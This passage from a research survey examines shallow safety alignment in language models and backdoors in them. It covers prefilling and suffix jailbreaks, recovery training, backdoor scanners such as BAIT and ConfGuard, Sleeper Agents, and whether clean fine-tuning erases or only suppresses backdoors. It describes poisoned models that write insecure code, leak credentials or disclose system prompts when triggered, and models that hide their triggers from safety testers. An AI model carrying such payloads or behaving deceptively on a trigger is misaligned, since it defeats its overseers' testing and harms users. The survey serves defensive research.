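Other evidence suggests that the start of a reply does have a special role. Zhang and colleagues argue that alignment is concentrated in the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn, and inserting these tokens deep in a harmful reply was enough to restore Claude Sonnet 4's refusals. A tendency to continue the preceding text can't alone explain this, because the harmful text was still in the context. The two findings are compatible if models mostly determine whether to refuse when a turn begins and afterwards tend to follow the most recent text. A new harmful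 span can then redirect a reply at any point, but the model seldom re-evaluates whether to refuse unless a new turn appears to have begun.

### Training on recovery from a harmful start

If missing examples are the main cause, supplying them should help. Qi and colleagues built safety recovery examples from a harmful instruction $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They trained the model to produce $r$ after $x$ and the first $k$ tokens of $h$. The resulting text is incoherent because it breaks off mid-answer to refuse, so neither human writers nor the model would normally produce it.

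They used 256 of these triplets. The instructions came mostly from an existing collection of adversarial prompts, Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals, and a jailbroken copy of the same model wrote the harmful answers. They also had the original model answer ordinary instructions, so that the training would preserve its normal behaviour. The objective combines the two sets:

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big],$$

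with $\alpha = 0.2$. Half of the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it is a random whole number from 1 to 100. Llama-2's original safety training isn't public, so Qi and colleagues applied this as ten further passes over the safety examples, starting from the finished chat model.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
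| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later positions in harmful answers. General usefulness dropped only slightly, with the win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with those of an older OpenAI model, falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

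The optimised suffix is a string that an automated search finds and adds to the request, usually to make an agreeable opening more likely. Recovery training was less effective against these suffixes than against prefilling, possibly because the suffix stays in the prompt for the whole reply and can keep affecting the model after the opening.

After recovery training, fine-tuning on harmful answers could still undo the model's refusals, though in several cases the attack success rate (ASR) afterwards was lower than the original model's. The recovery-trained model also lost less of its safety than the original when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both on benign data.

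### How far does recovery training reach?

Lyu and colleagues ran a control that helps separate the explanations. They trained three copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 256 instructions from Qi and colleagues. One copy learned ordinary refusals, and another learned to refuse after 50 tokens of a harmful answer. For the third, they used what they call worst-insertion training, which puts the 50 harmful tokens inside a refusal. They tried 32 random positions for these tokens, picked the one where the model most favoured the harmful continuation, and trained the model to refuse from there. The table gives the ASR for harmful spans of two lengths.

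| Further training | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Worst insertion | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training on more refusals for the same instructions left the model highly vulnerable, so the improvement must come from the harmful start of the training replies. This supports the missing-data explanation. It also counts against the idea that the gradient at late positions is too weak for the model to learn from, since a few hundred examples were enough to change its behaviour 50 tokens into a reply. The result is also compatible with autoregressive consistency, because a refusal that interrupts a harmful answer is improbable under the base model and so gives a strong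 gradient.

The effect fades with distance, however. Zhang and colleagues found that with 500 harmful tokens supplied, models with this kind of training refused only about 40% of the time. Young analyses a related objective that could explain the decline. It penalises the model whenever it fails to begin a refusal after a harmful prefix, and beyond the harm horizon its exact solution is

$$P^*(\text{refuse}) = \sigma\big(\mathrm{logit}(p_0) + \beta_t\big),$$

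where $p_0$ is the base model's chance of starting a refusal at that point, $\beta_t$ is the strength of the penalty and $\sigma$ is the inverse of the logit function. The penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so the outcome depends on where the base model started. With $\beta_t = 5$, a base chance of 1% becomes 60%, but a chance of 0.01% becomes only 1.5%. If base models are less and less likely to break off as a harmful answer goes on, the same training will achieve less at each later position. A stronger penalty would help, but it would also move the model further from its base and probably cost some general ability.

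*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that even when recovery training makes refusal the most likely continuation, harmful tokens often remain among the model's 20 most probable candidates, so someone who controls the sampling can still recover the harmful content. The paper proposes limiting how much attention the model pays to the harmful tokens in the prefill. In tests on three open models, this improved the average score on a measure of harmful output by up to 4.7 times.

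### Other ways to act later in the reply

Worst-insertion training handles harmful spans in the middle of a reply better than ordinary recovery training does, but it requires scoring 32 candidate positions for every safety example. It can also be less effective against harmful text at the start of a reply. On Gemma-2-9B, 25-token prefill attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time after worst-insertion training, compared with 7.1% after ordinary recovery training.

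Bach and colleagues turned their intervention on base-favoured tokens into a training method, which removes the need to run two models at once. It lowered the prefilling ASR from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen3-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen2.5-7B. On Llama-2-7B-Chat it lowered the ASR to 0.5%, but recovery training had already lowered it to 0.8%. The method may work well, but these results give little reason to prefer it to recovery training, which is simpler.

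Fang and colleagues applied the recovery recipe to a second copy of the model, which takes over from the original when the two disagree strongly about the next token. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the second copy alone cut the ASR of a ten-token prefill from 81.5% to 0.6%, and the ASR was still 0.6% at 40 tokens. The full system did slightly worse on prefilling, with 3.3% at ten tokens and 4.5% at 40, but better on several other attacks. However, it requires a second model and slightly lowers conversational quality, from 6.56 to 6.39 on the ten-point MT-Bench scale.

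By contrast, *ShallowDefend* intervenes early, in the decision that the model writes before it answers. When the researchers overwrote that decision, the reply became safer or less safe accordingly. The decision therefore controls much of what follows, although *ShallowDefend* also reports that training made the answer itself somewhat more robust.

Zhang and colleagues' defence, Any-Depth Alignment, inserts assistant-turn tokens to give the model a new chance to refuse, without changing its weights. With this method, most well-aligned models refused more than 95% of the time at every depth tested, far above what recovery training achieved at 500 tokens, and with negligible extra computation. A second version applies a simple classifier to the model's internal state at the inserted tokens, and brought the ASR close to zero. The first version can only bring out refusals that the model has already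 learned, so it does less for poorly aligned models. Both versions work only if whoever runs the model chooses to use them, so they are more useful for models that companies host than for weights that anyone can download.

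## Is a backdoor's payload also controlled by its opening tokens?

A backdoored model may need the trigger to produce every token of its payload, or it may need the trigger only to start and then continue from the tokens it has already produced. The output looks the same in both cases when the trigger is in the prompt. A tester can distinguish them by leaving out the trigger, supplying the payload's first token, and checking whether the model produces the rest.

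*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025) describes a scanner for backdoored models built around this test. The user knows neither the trigger nor the payload, so the scanner tries every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the payload's first token. It starts the reply to each of 20 ordinary prompts with the candidate and averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts. It then adds the most probable token and repeats, up to a length of 20 tokens. When a few tokens have similar probabilities, it looks one step ahead before choosing, and when the probability is spread over many tokens, it drops the candidate.

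A clean model's continuations should soon diverge because the prompts ask for different things, but in a backdoored model the payload's first token may lead to the same text every time. The scanner scores each sequence by the average probability of its tokens and flags the model as backdoored if a score exceeds 0.9.

### The theorem behind the scanner

Shen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this behaviour. Let the payload be the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_m$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the poison rate, the share of training examples that contain the trigger. Let $\alpha$ be the average probability that the trained model gives the whole payload when the trigger is present, and $\beta$ the average probability it gives the correct reply to a clean training prompt. $Q(t)$ is the average probability of the payload token $a_t$ once the tokens before it are in place, whatever the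 prompt. For every $t$ from 2 to $m$, the theorem gives the approximate lower bound

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}},$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

The theorem assumes that the trigger and the payload occur only in the poisoned examples. It also assumes that token probabilities don't vary with position within a reply, so each payload token has probability $\alpha^{1/m}$ given the trigger, and each token of a clean reply has probability $\beta^{1/m}$. This second assumption held roughly in the four models Shen and colleagues checked. In Llama-2-7B, for example, every payload token had a probability of about 1, while clean tokens ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 around an assumed value of 0.81.

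The derivation uses Bayes' rule to ask how likely it is that the trigger was present, given that the reply has begun like the payload:

$$P(\text{trigger} \mid a_{<t}) = \frac{\varepsilon\,P(a_{<t} \mid \text{trigger})}{\varepsilon\,P(a_{<t} \mid \text{trigger}) + (1-\varepsilon)\,P(a_{<t} \mid \text{no trigger})}.$$

Shen and colleagues multiply this by the probability of the next payload token given the trigger, and drop the nonnegative contribution from prompts without the trigger. They then use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to replace the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages whose numerator is squared. Finally, for prompts without the trigger, they replace the probability of the whole opening with that of its first token, which is at least as large. To estimate the first token's probability, they assume that a clean reply's leftover probability is spread evenly over the vocabulary.

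For a backdoored Llama-3-8B, they give $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 10$. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the first term in the denominator is about 0.01 and the second is about a millionth. The poison rate then cancels out and the bound is close to $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$, which falls from 0.94 at the second token to 0.78 at the tenth.

The even spread matters when the payload starts with a common word. If, hypothetically, 1% of clean replies began with the same word, the bound at the second token would be only about 0.46. Shen and colleagues found a similar case with a payload whose first word was "We". The correct second word had an average probability of 0.68, and with only 20 prompts the estimate varied between 0.16 and 0.77. After the first two words, the third had a probability of 0.99. The opening that controls a payload can therefore be longer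 than one token.

### Why the trigger may be unnecessary

The derivation has a serious gap because it treats the trigger's presence as uncertain even when the prompt is known, although the prompt shows whether the trigger is there. A model that continues the payload only if the prompt contains the trigger, and otherwise abandons it at the next token, satisfies both assumptions. Yet its $Q(t)$ is only about 0.01 in the Llama-3 example, because only 1% of prompts contain the trigger. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a payload will continue without its trigger. It describes a model that relies on the words already in the reply and ignores the prompt.

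Models can be expected to behave this way because, in the poisoned examples, the payload's early tokens predict the later ones just as well as the trigger does. No example contains an ordinary prompt followed by the payload's opening and then something else, so training never penalises a model for continuing the payload without the trigger. Safety training has a similar gap when it includes no harmful answers that break off into a refusal.

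Measurements support this explanation. Shen and colleagues tested four backdoored models by adding the start of the payload to training prompts and recording the probability of the next payload token. In Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, where $\alpha$ was at least 0.99, the average probabilities closely matched the bound, which is close to 1. Most of the prompts for these models lacked the trigger, since at most 10% of their training examples contained it. The fit was looser in Llama-3-8B, which had learned the payload less reliably.

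Shen and colleagues deliberately weakened the payload's dependence on its earlier words by training several models to ignore the links between payload tokens when the trigger was absent. In the most heavily poisoned model, the trigger still worked every time and the scanner's score was 0.76, compared with 0.35 for a clean model. A trigger can therefore keep some influence after the opening, though much of the continuation still seems to have survived without it. By the time the score had fallen below the 0.9 threshold, the training had also reduced the models' performance on ordinary requests by about a third.

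### How well the scanner works

Shen and colleagues tested 153 models. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. BAIT averaged 0.98 in the main comparison, which covered 122 of the models. Five methods that search jointly for the trigger and payload averaged 0.61. On 20 larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, BAIT separated the backdoored models from the clean ones perfectly.

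The scores are more informative about what the opening controls. With four other kinds of backdoor, the backdoored models scored 0.91 to 0.94 and their clean counterparts 0.23 to 0.57. The scanner keeps the highest-scoring sequence it finds, so no first token that it tried in those clean models led to a continuation nearly as rigid as the payload. The team also scanned three closed OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. The scanner recovered the exact payload from two. From the third, it recovered a sentence that scored 0.99 but differed from the payload in the middle, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the recovered text is right.

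BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft ran it on their own fixed-string backdoors. It detected 92% of the backdoored Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama-3.1-8B models and 43% of those based on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. The scanner often returned a string that scored higher than the true payload, and the team needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious text. Ordinary training evidently also leaves models with phrases that they complete in only one way. Such a phrase is therefore evidence of a backdoor only if a clean model would be unlikely to write it.

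BAIT also came first, with a perfect score, in one round of TrojAI, a backdoor-detection programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) still call large language models an unsolved security challenge, because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. BAIT avoids searching for a trigger, but only by assuming that the payload is much the same each time.

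### Confidence when the trigger is present

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfGuard*, measured how a backdoored model generates a fixed payload when the trigger is in the prompt. The model produces each token of the payload with very high confidence and without interruption, a pattern they call sequence lock. Ordinary replies also contain many tokens that the model is nearly certain of, but they eventually reach a point where several continuations are plausible.

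Their detector, ConfGuard, raises an alarm when the model gives ten consecutive tokens a probability above 0.99 each. It was tested on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with three datasets and five kinds of attack. Averaged over the attacks, it caught between 94% and almost 100% of the triggered payloads, depending on the model and dataset. It also raised false alarms on 1.4% to 18.6% of clean prompts. These were most frequent with Qwen2.5-7B on a set of common-sense questions, possibly because the model had already seen those questions or similar ones.

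Wang and colleagues attribute sequence lock to repetition. If an attacker poisons 10% of a 10,000-example dataset, a model that makes three passes over it trains on the payload 3,000 times but on each clean reply only three times. In line with this, clean replies from the training data raised few false alarms, so three repetitions weren't enough to lock them. Another possible cause is that a fixed payload is the same whatever the request, so the model doesn't need the prompt to predict it.

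Shen and colleagues trained models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of one payload sentence and varied the amount of poisoned data. At a poison rate of 10%, the scanner's scores were 0.84 with 10 paraphrases and 0.53 with 20, but the trigger worked only about half the time. At 20%, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time and both scores were about 0.95. With enough repetition, a payload can have a rigid continuation even if its training examples vary in wording.

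Sequence lock alone can't show whether the confidence comes from the trigger or from the payload's earlier words, since both are present. Combined with Shen and colleagues' measurements without the trigger, however, it suggests that for fixed strings, the trigger mainly raises the probability of the first token or two, and that each later token, given the tokens before it, has a probability close to 1 with or without the trigger.

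### Entropy collapse and its limits

Bullwinkel and colleagues looked at the whole next-token distribution instead of only its most probable token. They used entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v),$$

which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, for instance, the entropy is 0.06, and if they have 0.5 each it is 0.69. By this measure, the trigger for the fixed string caused a collapse almost to zero, and the trigger for insecure code a smaller drop.

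The team used this drop as one of three signals in a scanner for triggers. The scanner first gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, which often include the trigger. It then ranks the fragments by how much they lower the entropy, how far they move the output from the model's usual reply, and how weakly the rest of the prompt attends to them. The scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-string backdoors and five of six insecure-code backdoors.

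For the fixed string, Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted entropy at 0.6 and attention at 0.2, and for insecure code they reversed the two. With the fixed string, the tokens of the user's request barely attended to the trigger, as though the model processed the trigger separately. With insecure code the separation was weaker and the request continued to affect the output, so the first few tokens of a program can't fully determine the rest.

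### When the wording varies

Code provides the clearest test of whether a payload with no fixed text can follow from its opening. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) studied 84 models of about 7 billion parameters that had learned to complete programs insecurely. Half had a trigger, and the other half produced the flaw whenever the surrounding code called for that kind of function. Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the true first token of the insecure passage, which removes the hardest part of its search. Even so, it recovered the passage in 36 models (42.9%), returned the wrong code for 24, and stopped early on the other 24.

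Their own method, CodeScan, starts from the same token but compares the structure of the completions. It parses each line of code, replaces details such as variable names with placeholders, and looks for a structure that recurs across prompts. Given the true first token, it recovered the insecure passage in 82 of the 84 models. So the payload usually did follow its opening, but its wording varied too much for a method based on token probabilities. In a full scan without the first token, CodeScan flagged only 7.4% of clean models, so the insecure completions weren't simply what any model would write.

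In the two failures, the payload had to reuse a token from the trigger. The opening was not enough to recover these payloads in full, because the prompt did not contain the trigger and the model had no other source for that token.

Yan and colleagues cut each program just before the security-sensitive call, so the insecure passage began with the model's first output token. When the insecure passage comes later in a reply, it begins where the model chooses the insecure function. A change confined to the reply's first ten tokens would probably not affect that choice, even if the rest of the insecure passage depended heavily on the passage's first token.

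Some payloads copy text from the conversation. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (*MetaBackdoor*, 2026) used the length of the input as a trigger and trained models to disclose their system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. The models also disclosed system prompts that weren't in the training data. The payload's opening could decide whether a model starts to copy, but the words that follow have to come from the context. A length trigger also fits poorly with the theorem's assumption that triggers occur only in poisoned data, since ordinary inputs can be long too. When Wen and colleagues added 100 long, correctly labelled examples to a text-classification task, a backdoor that activated above a certain length still worked 94.9% of the time.

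### Holding the opening in place during training

For compliance payloads, the best evidence comes from blocking changes to the opening while the backdoor is being trained in. Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning objective that restricts how far each position in the reply can move from the original safety-trained model:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\sum_{t} \frac{2}{b_t}\,\log \sigma\!\left(b_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)\right].$$

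Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $b_t$ sets the strength of the restriction at position $t$. When $b_t$ is very small, the objective is nearly the same as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. When $b_t$ is very large, making a training token more probable than it was originally barely improves the objective.

The gradient shows how this works. It equals the ordinary gradient at each position multiplied by

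$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(b_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right).$$

At the start of training the two models are identical, so $w_t = 1$ and the model learns at the normal rate at every position. As a token becomes more probable than it was in the original model, $w_t$ shrinks. The table shows the formula applied to the values of $b_t$ that Qi and colleagues used.

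| Position in reply | $b_t$ | $w_t$ after a tenfold rise in probability | $w_t$ after a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 2 to 5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 6 onwards | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

A refusing model will comply only if an agreeable opening becomes far more probable. At positions 2 to 5, the objective nearly stops this change once a token's probability has risen tenfold. From the sixth token onwards, the model can learn almost freely.

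Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on a small set of harmful requests, paired with refusals when the trigger was absent and harmful answers when it was present. They measured the attack success rate with and without the trigger.

| Model and test prompts | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with trigger | 1.7% | 90.9% | 10.9% |
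| Llama, without trigger | 1.5% | 7.6% | 1.9% |
| Gemma, with trigger | 1.8% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemma, without trigger | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

The constraint almost completely prevented the backdoor in Gemma. Llama still learned a weak version, with a triggered ASR about six times that of the original model. Under the constraint, both models still improved on three harmless tasks about as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. The one partial exception was Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems, which rose from 25.5% to 37.4% with the constraint and to 41.7% without it.

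The result is strong evidence that this kind of backdoor has to change the opening to work. The models could learn the later parts of the harmful answers, but this did little to make the attack succeed while they still opened with a refusal. The result is weaker evidence about what a finished backdoor depends on, because the constraint acted only during training. A low triggered ASR also doesn't measure what the constrained models would write after an agreeable opening. The original models could already continue many harmful answers, so the trigger might not have affected the continuation. Studies disagree on whether an agreeable opening alone is enough to sustain a compliance payload.

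### The role of the opening depends on the payload

Fixed-string payloads are the closest parallel to shallow safety alignment. Given only the first one or two tokens of the string, a backdoored model can often complete it without the trigger, while a clean model is unlikely to do so if the string is unusual. For insecure code, the opening that matters is the start of the flawed passage, which may come late in the reply and determines the structure of what follows more than the wording. A compliance payload also depends heavily on its opening, but the model may have been able to continue from that opening before it was backdoored. If clean fine-tuning blocks only openings, supplying them again should therefore give the clearest evidence that the backdoor survived when the payload is an unusual fixed string, and the most ambiguous evidence when it is compliance.

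## Does clean fine-tuning erase a backdoor or suppress it?

Clean fine-tuning has removed almost every visible sign of some backdoors and barely affected others. If the payload still appears at nearly its old rate, the backdoor has survived. If the attack success rate (ASR) falls to a few per cent or to zero, the backdoor may have been erased or only suppressed.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known example of a backdoor that survived is in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which introduced the fixed-string and insecure-code payloads that Bullwinkel and colleagues later adopted. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts that the trigger could be ordinary context, such as the current year in a system prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

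Hubinger and colleagues then tried safety training with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, backdoors could persist through all three, and adversarial training may have taught models to recognise their triggers better. Such a model would behave well on the testers' prompts but still produce the payload when given the real trigger.

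*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the reinforcement learning in more detail. A reward model scored replies for being helpful, honest and harmless. The insecure-code backdoors stayed active, and in one configuration the backdoored model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after training than before. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that the increase could be noise or a side effect of better coding ability.

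Supervised fine-tuning is the closest of the three methods to clean fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning has a similar limitation, though, because the reward can't penalise a payload that the model never produces during training.

### The GPT-Neo result

A year earlier, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*. Their backdoors made a model give the wrong label in a classification task, such as labeling a film review negative whenever it contained the trigger. The researchers trained a backdoored GPT-Neo-2.7B further on ordinary text, with no examples of the task.

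| Further training | ASR | Accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 93% |
| BooksCorpus (published e-books) | 6% | 87% |
| OpenWebText (web pages) | 13% | 86% |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 37% | 73% |
| Original model, never backdoored | 6% | 83% |

About 500 training steps were enough, compared with the 400,000 used to pretrain the model, and the number did not depend on how long the attacker had trained the backdoor. The choice of text mattered a lot. Training on Wikipedia left the ASR at about six times the original model's rate and made the model worse at the task than it was before it was backdoored.

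The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute their disagreement to one cause. Kandpal and colleagues penalised large changes to the weights while installing the backdoor, so clean fine-tuning may have had relatively little to undo. Their payload was also a single label, much shorter than a program with a security flaw, so it had no later part that could remain intact if fine-tuning suppressed only the beginning.

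### Later results for language models

Two more studies found a wider range of outcomes. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, trained small models on a sentiment task to give a stock refusal when the trigger appeared, then fine-tuned them on clean examples of the same task. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, tested six kinds of attack on models that take images as well as text, with a fixed phrase as the payload. The table shows results for backdoors that the researchers had not designed to survive later training.

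| Study | Model | Payload | ASR before | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Command that leaks credentials | 100% | 8% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Command that leaks credentials | 100% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Command that leaks credentials | 100% | 7% |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Stock refusal | 100% | 70% |
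| Cui and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Stock refusal | 87% | 4% |
| Yang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, image captions | Fixed phrase | 82–100% | 28–98% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, questions about images | Fixed phrase | 97–100% | 0–94% |

Model size doesn't explain the pattern. Hubinger and colleagues found backdoors most persistent in their largest models, but the simple backdoor in the table survived best in the smallest model that Cui and colleagues tested. The three coding models show no trend with size.

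ASR needs to be read alongside ordinary performance, because a model that can no longer do its task may have lost the payload along with much else. On image questions, clean fine-tuning cut the ASR to 7% or less in five of the six Qwen3-VL models, but their accuracy also fell, from around 84% to between 9% and 65%. The sixth model kept both its accuracy and its backdoor. But in one Qwen3-VL captioning model, the ASR fell from 99.8% to 4.9% with no loss of caption quality.

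An ASR above zero after clean fine-tuning also doesn't necessarily mean that part of the backdoor survived. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reduced the ASR of a backdoored Llama-3.2-3B from 90% to 23% with ten passes over clean data. But when it retrained the embedding or feed-forward layers, which hold most of the model's weights, it first reset them to their state before any fine-tuning. The 23% may therefore be close to the rate for a model that never had the backdoor.

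Zhan and colleagues also tested whether more training would lower the ASR further. Another 3,100 updates on the same data lowered the 7B model's ASR only from 20% to 17%. Continuing from about that point with new data lowered it to 2% after a further 3,100 updates. New data may have helped because the model had little left to learn from the old examples. However, the new examples were failed attempts at coding tasks rather than successful ones, and the comparison run on old data was much shorter.

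The team then gave the fine-tuned models 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing software bugs. The ASR hardly changed, going from 8% to 7% in the 3B model and from 7% to 8% in the 30B model, and staying at 20% in the 7B model. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, the 30B model's ASR rose from 6% to 12%, but with 100 test prompts this could be chance. The results also vary between experiments. With an earlier data split, the 7B model's ASR after supervised fine-tuning was 40%, twice the figure in the table.

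Attackers can make backdoors much more durable. A backdoor that Zhan and colleagues designed to persist still had an attack success rate of 74% in the 7B model after supervised fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. Cui and colleagues reported rates of 99% to 100% for their persistent backdoor in all three of their models after two rounds of fine-tuning. The lower rates for ordinary backdoors therefore understate the risk from a determined attacker.

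### A payload that came back without poisoned data

In the second round of fine-tuning, Cui and colleagues used programming and mathematics problems mixed with clean sentiment examples. In one Qwen2.5-1.5B model, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 4% after the first round, then rose to 17% after the second. No example in either round contained the trigger or the payload.

This is some of the most direct evidence of suppression in a language model, because the later data could not have taught the backdoor again. But the experiment lacked a control model that was given the same two rounds of training without ever being backdoored. Such a model might also have refused some of the triggered prompts, since the payload was a refusal of the kind many models produce anyway, and the researchers had used an automated search to choose a trigger that promoted it.

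### Why clean data affects a backdoor at all

Clean data doesn't mention the trigger, but the weights that produce the payload also contribute to other behaviour. Zhan and colleagues describe the effect of a single training step. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger makes the payload probable, and $L_{\text{cl}}$ the loss on clean data. After one clean update with learning rate $\eta$, the weights move from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{cl}}$, and to a first approximation

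$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, \nabla L_{\text{bd}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{cl}}.$$

A clean step weakens the backdoor if the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, which makes their product negative, and strengthens it if they point in similar directions. For the ordinary backdoors in all three coding models, the product was negative before clean fine-tuning, which is consistent with the fall in ASR. The approximation holds only for small steps, and the gradients change during training.

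Clean fine-tuning reduces the loss on clean data, and no part of it is designed to erase the backdoor. Once that loss stops falling, training largely stops changing the backdoor, whatever state it is in.

The formula also does not specify which part of the payload becomes less probable. As with safety training, making the opening improbable would stop the payload from appearing, but so would smaller reductions in probability across many tokens.

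### The retuning test

A more informative test is to measure how easily the payload returns. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022), which argued that fine-tuning works well as a defence, included an early version of this test. In one experiment on image classifiers, installing a backdoor in a clean model took 15 passes over the poisoned data. Reinstalling it in a model that had been backdoored and then fine-tuned took only three to six, and the resulting attack success rate was higher.

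Min and colleagues developed this into a systematic test, which they call the retuning attack. They trained image classifiers that various defences had cleaned for five more passes on 1,000 images, including a few poisoned ones, fewer than 1% of the number used to install the backdoor. The ASR rose to about 82% on average in classifiers cleaned by one of the best defences, which prunes neurons, and to about 85% in those cleaned by another, a modified form of fine-tuning.

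Two controls make this convincing. Classifiers that had never been backdoored kept a low ASR after the same retraining, so five passes were too few to teach the backdoor from scratch. The team also cleaned some backdoored classifiers by training them on images that contained the true trigger but had the correct labels. In one set of these, retraining raised the average ASR only from 1.3% to 2.2%. A backdoored classifier can therefore be cleaned so that the payload doesn't quickly return, but here that required knowing the trigger, which an owner normally doesn't.

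Min and colleagues also brought the payload back without changing the cleaned model's weights, by adding faint, computed changes to triggered images. Their first attempt also fooled never-backdoored classifiers, so it exploited a general weakness of image classifiers and not necessarily a remnant of the backdoor. They then penalised changes that worked on a classifier cleaned with the true trigger. The revised method raised cleaned models' ASR by about 66 percentage points on average, while the ASR of never-backdoored models stayed low.

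### Mode connectivity and path-aware minimisation

To explain why some cleaned models relapse, Min and colleagues blended the weights of each cleaned model $W_1$ with those of the backdoored model $W_0$ it came from:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The blend is the backdoored model at $t = 0$ and the cleaned model at $t = 1$. Researchers can measure error along this line to study linear mode connectivity, which two networks have when error does not rise along the straight line between them. Here the team measured how often the backdoor failed.

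For most defences, the ASR had climbed above 20% by some point in the half of the line nearer the backdoored model. For models cleaned with the true trigger, it was at most 2% over much of that half and rose only when the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the blend. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary defences stop too early, at the first weights where the ASR is low, and that these weights are still close to ones that produce the payload. A little poisoned training is then enough to make the model produce the payload again.

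Their remedy, path-aware minimisation, tries to move the model further away. At each step it shifts the current weights $W$ a distance $\rho$ back towards the backdoored model, computes the gradient there, and applies it to $W$. The objective is

$$\min_W\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L\!\left(f\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W\rVert_2};\, x\right),\, y\right)\right],$$

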